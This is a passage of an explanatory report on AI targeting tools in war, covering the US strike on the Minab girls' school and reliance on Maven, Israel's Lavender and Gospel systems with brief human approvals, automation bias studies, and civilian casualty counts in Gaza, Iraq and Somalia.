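Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, the officials told Bloomberg, but the information reached the public much more slowly. In early March, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters) reported that military investigators thought US responsibility likely. On March 11, Barnes and colleagues reported the preliminary finding that Centcom officers had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. President Trump had meanwhile blamed Iran and wrongly suggested that it might also have Tomahawks, though the United States is the only country in the war that uses them.

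On March 13, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. The investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The general submitted his findings to Centcom in April. On May 19, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

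The military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Analysts had finished the first two, which establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did, within a week. In the third, the DIA usually reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that review, three sources told CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One of them said that Centcom had "locked down" the investigation. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay since April came from years-old failures that needed more examination.

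Both explanations are possible. An outside general is a better judge of the DIA's mistakes than the DIA itself. But the third stage would not have determined who was at fault, and its findings could have helped officers who were still choosing targets in Iran. According to the sources, only a handful of officers had access to what the interviews revealed.

The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its conclusions on September 17. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that the investigators had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the school strike and another on a sports facility the same day, and that both were war crimes. They said the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the school was a military target, and that the failure "went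 beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. The Pentagon declined to comment, though a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

In mid-October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold their own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The report was still unpublished in early December 2026, so almost everything known about its contents comes from unnamed officials. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School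 Attack* in Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah.

### Old records or trust in Maven

Officials who described the preliminary inquiry in March said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to a common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can search far more information than an analyst can.

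An earlier case supports the first part of this argument. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and an air strike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

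The claim that AI would have done better is harder to judge. A simple internet search might well have found the school. But Maven identified objects in images correctly only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Those figures make it unwise to assume that the image-recognition tools would have spotted a new wall and a playground, though they don't refute the claim, because they measure a different task and the software may have improved since.

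Bloomberg's September report described a larger role for Maven in the failure. The officials said some Centcom staff relied too much on it and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its product. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

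Most of these claims can be true together. People let the record go out of date, and some of their colleagues later relied on software to catch the error. Palantir may be right that the contract did not require such a check, but if staff believed Maven was checking, they had less reason to check themselves. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. An automated check was therefore technically possible, whether or not Palantir was obliged to provide one.

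The reports from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to reconcile. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders set aside alerts about old data. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described staff who expected Maven to warn them. Perhaps commanders dismissed general warnings while staff below them took the absence of a specific one as a good sign. The alerts also may not have appeared in Maven. The Pentagon's report could settle this. If commanders overrode clear warnings, better software alone would not have saved the school.

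The database error predates Maven's use in this campaign, and the 2019 remark would have been in the same unconnected tool without Maven. Automation probably mattered more in the final days, because it let a few people assemble a very long list quickly. But the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first day, and officials told Bloomberg that this order compressed the time for finalizing targets. With the same software and a shorter list, analysts would have had more time for each site. They might still have missed the school, since earlier reviewers who were not preparing for an imminent war had missed it.

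### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 150 to nearly 200, partly because of early uncertainty and partly because of confusion over whether a figure covers only children or everyone. In March, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (Türk, 2026) gave a reported total of 168 that included pupils, teachers and school staff. Iranian state media later used the same number for the children alone and added 14 adults. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) gives a lower total of at least 156 in its account of the UN mission's findings.

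| Date in 2026 | Reported deaths | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 150 students, according to Iran's ambassador in Geneva | Stewart and Ali |
| March 11 | At least 175, according to Iranian officials | Barnes and colleagues |
| March 12 | At least 165 civilians | Michigan Public |
| March 27 | 168, including staff | Türk |
| May 19 | About 180 | Bloomberg Government |
| June 28 | Nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children | Los Angeles Times |
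| July 16 | 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media | Cohen |
| September 18 | At least 156 | YAC News |
| September 21 | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |
| October 5 | At least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers | WBOI |
| Late November | 168 children, according to Iran's president | Al-Ahed News |

The best-supported total is probably about 156, because it comes with a breakdown. Mehr News Agency attributes one version to Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, who counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic, and the unborn child of a teacher, for a total of 156. Without the unborn child the total is 155, the number that Al-Ahed News attributes to Iranian reports.

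The state media count of 168 children and 14 adults doesn't fit this list, which includes 26 teachers as well as other adults. The most likely explanation is that someone repeated an early total for everyone as a count of children, although no source confirms this. The small difference between 120 and 123 children remains unexplained. The US government has not published its own count. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News in March that every figure then available came from the Iranian authorities. Drop Site's reporters have since spoken to teachers, parents and rescue workers, but a full list of names checked independently of both governments would be better evidence.

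No published account gives the number of civilian deaths planners expected from the strike, or indicates whether anyone at Centcom made a collateral damage estimate for the building.

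## What human approval adds when reviewers have seconds

Israeli and US officials respond to concerns about targeting software by saying that a person approves every target. How much that approval protects civilians depends on what the person does before giving it. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man.

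The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. B. said that telling a man's voice from a woman's didn't take long, and that he did it for dozens of names a day. If the person was male, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to the civilian casualty estimate. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers had looked for other mistakes at first, but they stopped once they saw that the software was usually right.

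Rubber-stamp approval is human sign-off that almost never changes the machine's recommendation. If 90 percent of a list is correct, as the army's sample suggested for Lavender, even a perfect reviewer would approve 90 percent of it, so a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. But a perfect reviewer would also reject the wrong 10 percent, and B. could find only the women among them.

### What a voice can reveal

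Officers described several ways in which the software picked out the wrong person. A check of sex catches very few of them.

| Mistake | Does a male voice check catch it? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's wife now has his phone | Yes | Her voice |
| His brother, son or friend has the phone | No | Comparing the user's voice or face with the militant's |
| A civilian has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | Date of birth or relatives' names |
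| A civil defence worker has a militant's pattern of calls | No | Evidence of his job |
| A man left Hamas years ago | No | Recent evidence of what he does |

Listening for a male voice doesn't detect phones passed to other men, which B. said caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The check doesn't protect teenage boys either, and one officer said Lavender had marked some minors. It can also reject a correct target if his wife is using his phone when the officer listens.

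Suppose a list has 1,000 names and 100 of them are wrong. If half of the wrong names belong to women, checking that each target is male removes 50 people and raises the list from 90 to about 95 percent correct. But the mistakes the officers described mostly involved men, such as namesakes, police officers and militants' brothers. If 10 of the 100 are women, the list becomes about 91 percent correct, and 90 men who are not militants stay on it.

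### Units that demanded more

Other units checked more. Kingsley and his colleagues at the New York Times reported that some waited to overhear a man talk about his role in Hamas. A few elite intelligence units had more time to find small numbers of senior leaders, while units attached to the infantry divisions preparing to invade had very little time to find tens of thousands of junior men.

The Washington Post investigation carried by NZ Herald reports the widest range of vetting times, from three minutes to five hours for a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel in the early days of the war. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division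 attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male, which supports B.'s account.

The soldier also described a check that could catch cases where a target had given his phone to someone else. The army obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he wouldn't describe, and used facial recognition software to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but they established only a man's identity, and some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that he was still an active member.

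The Israeli military rejects the claim that its analysts merely confirmed the software's choices. It told the Guardian that, under IDF directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. However, the longer IDF statement describes an analyst's examination of a Gospel suggestion as a review of the sources behind it, plus additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could satisfy this rule by rereading the phone records the software used. That might reveal a mistake in the software's reasoning, but it wouldn't be an independent check on the records.

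*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how people respond to military software, sides with the military on one point. A footnote says that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. It cites the Post's investigation, which shows that many reviews lasted much longer than 20 seconds. But the investigation also contains the second account of male-only checks, so it can't support the conclusion that B. was wrong.

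Practice probably depended on the unit, the week and the target's rank. Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

### How many hours a real review takes

Lavender's list reportedly peaked at 37,000 names. Checking them all would take about 206 person-hours at 20 seconds each (37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600), or 37,000 person-hours at an hour each.

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory around the clock in the early days of the war. The last column of this table is calculated as if all 300 worked eight-hour shifts and did nothing but check names.

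| Time per name | Person-hours for 37,000 names | Time for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | About 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 15 working days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 working days |

Spending an hour on each name was therefore not absurd, even for the whole list of 37,000. In practice, only some of the 300 staff vetted targets, they had to check buildings as well as people, and the list kept changing. But the army only needed to review the people it was about to bomb.

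An Israeli intelligence official told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. This is true if the army accepts as many targets as the software generates. The army could instead have limited targets to the number its reviewers could check, and struck fewer houses.

The head of the US mapping agency put Maven's rate at 1,000 recommendations an hour. To keep up, a command would need six people if each check took 20 seconds and 1,000 people if each took an hour.

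B.'s account suggests that a lack of time doesn't fully explain the short checks. At 20 seconds each, even 90 names a day would have taken him half an hour. He presumably had other work, such as locating people and examining civilian casualty estimates, but he could have spent two minutes on each name and finished in three hours.

To judge whether a man's phone calls show that he is a fighter, a reviewer needs good Arabic as well as time. According to the Post, Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists while hiring engineers. Some units relied on software to translate calls. An Israeli intelligence officer described using Microsoft's Azure platform to search transcribed and translated conversations, which the military can then compare with its own targeting systems, according to Fortune (2025). But an internal audit had found that some of the military's Arabic software misunderstood slang.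 For example, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb. The software couldn't tell when someone meant the fruit, and a reviewer who had only the translation might not notice the mistake.

### How quotas shorten the check

Officers described daily target quotas to the Times, but no published account gives their size. In a +972 Magazine report on the Gospel, summarised by Common Dreams, an officer said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" and that there was no time to examine a target in depth.

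A quota of approved targets makes each rejection expensive for the reviewer, who has to find a replacement:

minutes per name = minutes in the shift × (1 − share rejected) ÷ quota

Suppose the quota is 50 approved targets in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who rejects nobody has 9.6 minutes for each name. One who rejects 30 percent has to examine about 71 names to approve 50, which leaves 6.7 minutes for each. Finding evidence to reject a name also takes time, so the more careful reviewer falls behind first, and the easiest way to catch up is to stop looking for reasons to reject people.

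Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might treat the short-lived daily limit of 500 endangered civilians as a quota.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even without a quota, a reviewer may accept a machine's output, or the lack of a warning, without enough checking. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when an officer approves a shopkeeper as a target because Lavender gave him a high score. Someone who fails to act because the machine gave no warning makes an error of omission. The US staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may have made an error of this kind.

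People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. Telling reviewers to distrust software in general could therefore also lead to deaths.

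Reliable software makes automation bias worse. A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. B. similarly said that officers checked for mistakes at first and later relied on the system. A reviewer who has approved 30 correct names in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

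### The West Point experiment

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz built an aircraft identification task to measure aversion to AI and automation bias. They first ran it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published the results in 2024. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

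In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 finished the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and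 whether the advice was right.

The last three rows of this table cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

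By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimated chances come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They are about twice as high as the raw figures, probably because the raw figures also count rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The margins of error are wide (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public) but don't overlap.

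The figures for algorithm aversion are less trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report 1,592 such rounds for the public, when only about 1,560 rounds should have included any AI advice (702 people, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many of the people in the last row had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

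The paper's tables and text also disagree on the overall switching rates. In the tables, the public changed their answers in 23 percent of rounds and cadets in 14 percent, while the text gives 11.6 and 6.5 percent. Cadets switched less often in both versions.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill at the task could also explain the difference. With two possible answers, the public's 52 percent in practice was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for skill, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of it. The groups also answered three years apart, and the cadets came from a single US academy while the public sample came from nine countries.

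The cadets were less cautious when told that the adviser was well tested, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds, compared with 4.6 percent when it wasn't described that way. Whether the adviser was human made almost no difference. The researchers regard this reliance on testing as good judgment, and outside the laboratory it often would be, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. If an army tells its reviewers that a system such as Lavender has passed a 90 percent accuracy test, sensible officers could check less, even after the army lowers the threshold and the test result no longer applies.

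The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It also gave participants the evidence they needed to check the advice, so even 10 seconds could be useful. A reviewer who has only a name, a score and a voice on the phone can't work out in 10 seconds whether the man is a fighter, and even 10 minutes might not be enough. The results also can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft as well.

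Other recent military research has focused on attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with members of the US military, in which Paul Lushenko randomly varied the features of hypothetical AI systems. Together with an earlier survey of cadets, it suggests that soldiers trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and supervise it. They might not keep to those views on a night shift with a quota to meet. A more direct test of rushed review would give some trained analysts 20 seconds and others an hour with the same files, and compare how many planted mistakes each group found.

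### Why people miss rare errors

Research on airport security and medical screening suggests that careful people also miss mistakes because mistakes are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner and answer that nothing is there.

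People may miss rare items partly because they press the button too hastily. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that volunteers missed far fewer rare items if they could correct their last answer, although volunteers in later experiments with harder images still missed many. An officer who approves a strike at night for the early morning could in principle correct a hasty answer, but would need a reason to reopen the file.

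Rarity probably explains little of what went wrong with Lavender. If one name in 10 was wrong, an officer checking 50 names a day would have met about five mistakes a day, which is enough to keep someone alert if the mistakes are visible. The volunteers could have seen the tool by looking longer, but B. could not have learned whose phone it was by listening longer to a male voice. Missing rare errors may be a bigger danger with very accurate lists. If one building in 500 is a school, a reviewer could approve targets for weeks without seeing one.

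### Bias or orders

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a protocol that didn't require them to look at the evidence behind a name. One said that because of the scale, "mistakes were treated statistically", and that officers went ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular man. This differs from automation bias, in which a person could check the machine but doesn't. Kahn and colleagues recognise the distinction, writing that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior levels of the organisation and not with a biased operator.

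Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions about Israel's software, to which no outsider has had independent access. He argued that if things are going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules". The 20-second check is good evidence for his view, since people chose it. But the software made that rule attractive, because without a program that could produce tens of thousands of names, officers would have had no long list to approve at that speed.

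Training like West Point's might help an officer who trusts the software too much, but it wouldn't help one whose orders are to check the target's sex and move on.

Reviews that last seconds weaken the claim that a human in the loop is enough. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Democracy Now! that people defend these systems as safe because a human will correct the AI's mistakes, but that under the time pressure of war the human just approves its decisions. That is too strong as a generalization, because some Israeli units spent hours on a target and rejected names that others would have accepted. But a person's approval doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the target, since the paperwork could carry the same signature either way.

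### The officers who preferred the machine

B. did not regret relying on Lavender, which he said had proven itself. He said that everyone in his unit had lost people on October 7, that the machine "did it coldly", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

The officer has a point about consistency, because a program gives the same data the same score whoever is on duty, while an angry analyst might see a fighter in every young man. Slower human review would not necessarily have been fairer in October 2023, since another officer, D., described hysteria among the professional staff.

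The software didn't keep anger out of the process, because people still chose the threshold, decided who counted as a Hamas operative, and set how many civilians they were willing to kill. D. said that the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge". A program applies such choices consistently, even when they are bad. B. compared the machine with a grieving soldier working alone, but the army could have used both and required a second source before acting on either. He added that the machine's coldness "made it easier", which is a benefit for the officers but might also have removed a reason to hesitate.

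Another intelligence officer said that verification was worth an officer's time if the target was a senior commander but not if he was a junior militant, and that in war an army has to live with the resulting mistakes. If 10 percent of names are wrong and an hour's review of each name catches half of the mistakes, 1,000 hours of work prevent 50 mistaken strikes, or one for every 20 hours. Each of those strikes could have killed a whole family and no militant. Preventing one seems worth 20 hours of an analyst's time, unless the army was so short of analysts that it had to leave more dangerous targets alone.

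### What a reviewer needs to change the outcome

A reviewer needs more time when there is more evidence to check. Ten seconds can be enough to compare an aircraft with a picture, but tracing residents' phones could take more than an hour. The right evidence also depends on the software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another, so critics should name the system they mean. For example, the Gospel lists buildings, so a recent photograph might help a reviewer check its output, but a voice on the phone would not.

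Reviewers should check a recommendation against evidence from a separate source. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs against automation bias make users verify the output independently and think critically about it. The software's explanations can backfire if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially with users who know little about AI. A screen that lists the reasons for a high score may only make the score more convincing.

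Reviewers also need to know when they are looking at a machine's prediction. According to the Post, analysts could click through to see the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the person writing the report always knew. A commander may therefore mistake a statistical guess for an informant's report and approve it with more confidence than it deserves.

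The reviewer must also have the authority to reject a target. The IDF's procedures formally give analysts this authority. But officers who used Lavender said they had to treat its output almost as an order. If so, an analyst who doubted a name would have had to justify rejecting it but not approving it.

Finally, refusing a target must not harm the reviewer. Wood and colleagues say decision-support software may also worsen action bias, the tendency to prefer acting over waiting. In Gaza, the pressure was all towards action. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. Approving a wrong target carried little risk by comparison. As of December 2024, Kingsley knew of only two officers whom the army had fired over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.

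Unit 8200 once had a custom that protected objectors by letting low-level analysts bypass their immediate bosses and take warnings to senior commanders. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that the unit's emphasis on technology had eroded this custom before the war. They gave the example of an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders before October 7.

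## What the casualty records show, and why the estimates were not tested

To check its civilian casualty estimates, an army has to record each estimate before the strike, count the dead afterwards, and compare the two figures over many strikes. One strike proves little, because an unexpected visitor or a bomb that fails to explode can make a sound estimate look wrong. Over a few hundred strikes, most of this luck cancels out, and the remaining gap is the model's error.

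Suppose an army does this for 200 strikes and sorts them by whether the phone network was working when it made the estimate:

| Phone network | Strikes | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 150 | 600 | 900 | 1.5 |
| Down | 50 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| All strikes | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | 2.5 |

Planners expected four deaths per strike whether the phone network was working or down, but on average six people died when it was working and 22 when it was down. If the army multiplied every estimate by 2.5, it would expect 10 deaths per strike, which is too high for the first group and less than half the true number for the second. The army should correct the two groups separately, or stop using phone data during outages. It then has to test the model again on new strikes, because the corrected estimates change which buildings fall within the civilian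 casualty limit.

A small sample can expose a large error. The Washington Post described a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, in which analysts used software that showed a green light if it estimated a building's occupancy at 25 percent or less. A green light was enough to send the target to a commander. Suppose the estimates for 50 such buildings average four deaths per building, while the true average is 10 with a standard deviation of 12. The standard error is 12 ÷ √50, or about 1.7, so the average from a count of deaths in this one campaign would fall between 6.7 and 13.3 about 95 percent of the time, well above the estimate of four.

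### What Israeli reviews left out

According to Kingsley, eleven officers involved in selecting targets said that the Israeli military rarely tried to count how many civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. The military therefore had almost no way to measure the accuracy of the phone-based model. When US officers and air force analysts warned that the model was unreliable, nobody had the figures to check whether they were right.

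The military said that a panel appointed by its chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. If the panel chose those strikes because something seemed to have gone wrong, its findings could establish misconduct but would probably exaggerate the model's average error. A fair test would need a random sample of all strikes, including those nobody complained about.

Counting the dead in Gaza was hard. The first reports of the strike on the Malaka house emerged three days later, when the phone network came back. One of the surviving brothers said that most of the dead never entered the official records, because hospitals register deaths and the bodies stayed under the rubble. An army with no troops in the neighbourhood can't send anyone to check how many people a strike killed.

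Outsiders could still link many deaths to particular strikes. In the first month of the war, Israeli forces published more than 600 video clips of their own strikes. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, a study of October 2023, describes how the group's investigators spent nine months comparing the clips with reports of civilian harm at known locations. They matched clips to 17 incidents, in which at least 448 civilians died, 204 of them children. The army had a much easier starting point because it knew the time and coordinates of every strike.

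Slowing the bombing would not have removed the need to check the estimates against counts of the dead. A force that doesn't count repeats the same error whether it carries out 10 strikes a day or 400, though at the slower rate it harms fewer people each day. If it does count, it can collect 200 strikes to check in half a day at the faster rate, compared with almost three weeks at the slower one. But if counting the dead takes ten days, the faster force will have carried out 4,000 strikes with the faulty model before it gets the first results, compared with 100 for the slower force. An army that plans to bomb quickly therefore has more reason to test its model on past strikes before the war.

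### Airwars' count of October 2023

Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, according to Kingsley. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding about a decade earlier.

The group's own study covers October 7 to 31 and draws on 606 incidents, 551 of which killed at least one civilian. Researchers search local-language posts and news reports, look for names, establish the location and review each case in several stages. They recorded a minimum of 5,139 and a maximum of 6,668 civilians killed over the 25 days. They counted 195 incidents with at least 10 deaths and 65 with at least 20, which is consistent with the figure of 136 with at least 15.

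Airwars's civilian count could be too high or too low. It treats a person as a civilian unless there is public evidence of a link to an armed group, so it may count some fighters as civilians. But it had not yet published about 200 incidents from the same 25 days when it analysed the data. In a separate check of nearly 3,000 names it had collected for the first 17 days, Airwars found 75 percent on the Gaza health ministry's list. Israel disputes the ministry's figures.

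Only 26 of the 606 incidents, about 4 percent, came with public evidence that a militant had died. The study can't show what share of the targets were genuine, because Airwars leaves out strikes that killed only militants, some targets escaped, armed groups may not announce their losses, and many bombs were meant for tunnels or other sites.

### Gaza compared with Mosul and Raqqa

Israel has argued that civilian harm in Gaza was similar to or lower than in comparable wars, including the US-led campaign against the Islamic State group. Airwars used the same method for both wars. The deadliest month in its earlier records was March 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. The averages in this table are calculated from Airwars' totals.

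| | Iraq, March 2017 | Gaza, October 7–31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 1,470 | 5,139 |
| Incidents with at least 10 deaths | 46 | 195 |
| Average deaths in those incidents | 29 | 20 |
| Incidents with at least 20 deaths | 26 | 65 |
| Average deaths in those incidents | 41 | 33 |

Compared with the worst month in Mosul, Gaza stands out mainly for how many deadly strikes there were. Airwars concludes that Gaza was also worse by the number of civilians killed per incident, but its evidence is mostly the number of very deadly incidents, and those incidents killed more people on average in Iraq. The share of lethal incidents with 10 or more deaths was similar, at just over a third in Gaza and just under a third in Mosul.

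Poor reporting from Mosul may distort the comparison. Only 4 percent of victims there have been publicly named, against 90 percent in Gaza, so researchers probably missed many small incidents in Mosul, which would raise its average. The wars also differed in the armies involved, the rules, the bombs and how easily civilians could leave. In Raqqa, the Islamic State's Syrian stronghold, Airwars counted at most 2,556 civilians killed by the US-led coalition in four months, half of Gaza's toll in 25 days. These comparisons cannot show what software contributed.

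### Why so many people died

The toll from an air campaign can be broken into three parts:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilians within range × share of them killed

More strikes kill more civilians. Bombing men at home puts more civilians within reach of each strike, as does a looser casualty limit, because officers can then bomb fuller houses. Heavier bombs reach more people and kill a larger share of them. An estimate that is too low also lets officers bomb fuller houses, but without anyone having authorised the higher toll. If the target list wrongly identifies a civilian as a militant, killing him adds another civilian death.

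Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike, so nobody can divide the deaths neatly among the causes. If 100 strikes kill four civilians each, 400 people die. If the number of strikes doubles and each kills six, 1,200 die. Of the extra 800 deaths, the additional strikes alone would have caused 400 and the deadlier strikes alone 200. The remaining 200 happen only because both changed.

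For Gaza, there is strong evidence that the number of strikes, the weight of the bombs and the choice of homes as targets all affected civilian casualties. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the next eight months combined. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 percent of the munitions dropped in the first two weeks. Two senior Israeli officials told Kingsley that the air force destroyed whole office towers with one-ton bombs even when a smaller weapon could have killed the target. A senior officer replied that tunnels required heavy munitions.

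Airwars found that more than nine in ten of the women and children died in residential buildings, and that 88 percent of all the victims died alongside a relative. Striking people at home has long endangered civilians outside Gaza too. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a study of 884 US and coalition air operations between 2007 and May 2025, in which night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official for civilian protection, said that forces can find a target at home more easily at night, but that his family is there too.

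Two attacks on the same man show how a change in the rules on warnings could affect the number of deaths. In 2014, Israel bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers first telephoned two neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile, known as a roof knock. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. A few hours after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the high command made roof knocks optional. On October 10, a jet struck without warning while al-Najjar was visiting his siblings, and killed him and 20 members of his family. Israel had known who he was for years, so it didn't need Lavender to put him on a list.

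Some strikes also killed many people without any error in the estimate, because commanders knowingly endangered more than 100 civilians to reach a Hamas leader. One such strike killed Ibrahim Biari and, Airwars estimated, at least 125 others.

Errors in target lists and casualty estimates are harder to measure than orders and bomb counts, which leave records. People find these errors only if they compare the file with what the bomb hit. The lack of figures is therefore not evidence that such errors were rare.

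Software also affected the first term of the formula. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that when the prewar list ran low, the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the bombing to continue without a break. Even if every target was correct, deaths from the extra strikes resulted partly from automation and equally from the decision to keep up the pace.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

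Only one study so far has compared civilian deaths before and after a military introduced targeting AI. Airwars and The Intercept published the study, which covers Somalia, in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that US special forces at Baledogle airbase received Project Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the study's results.

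| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
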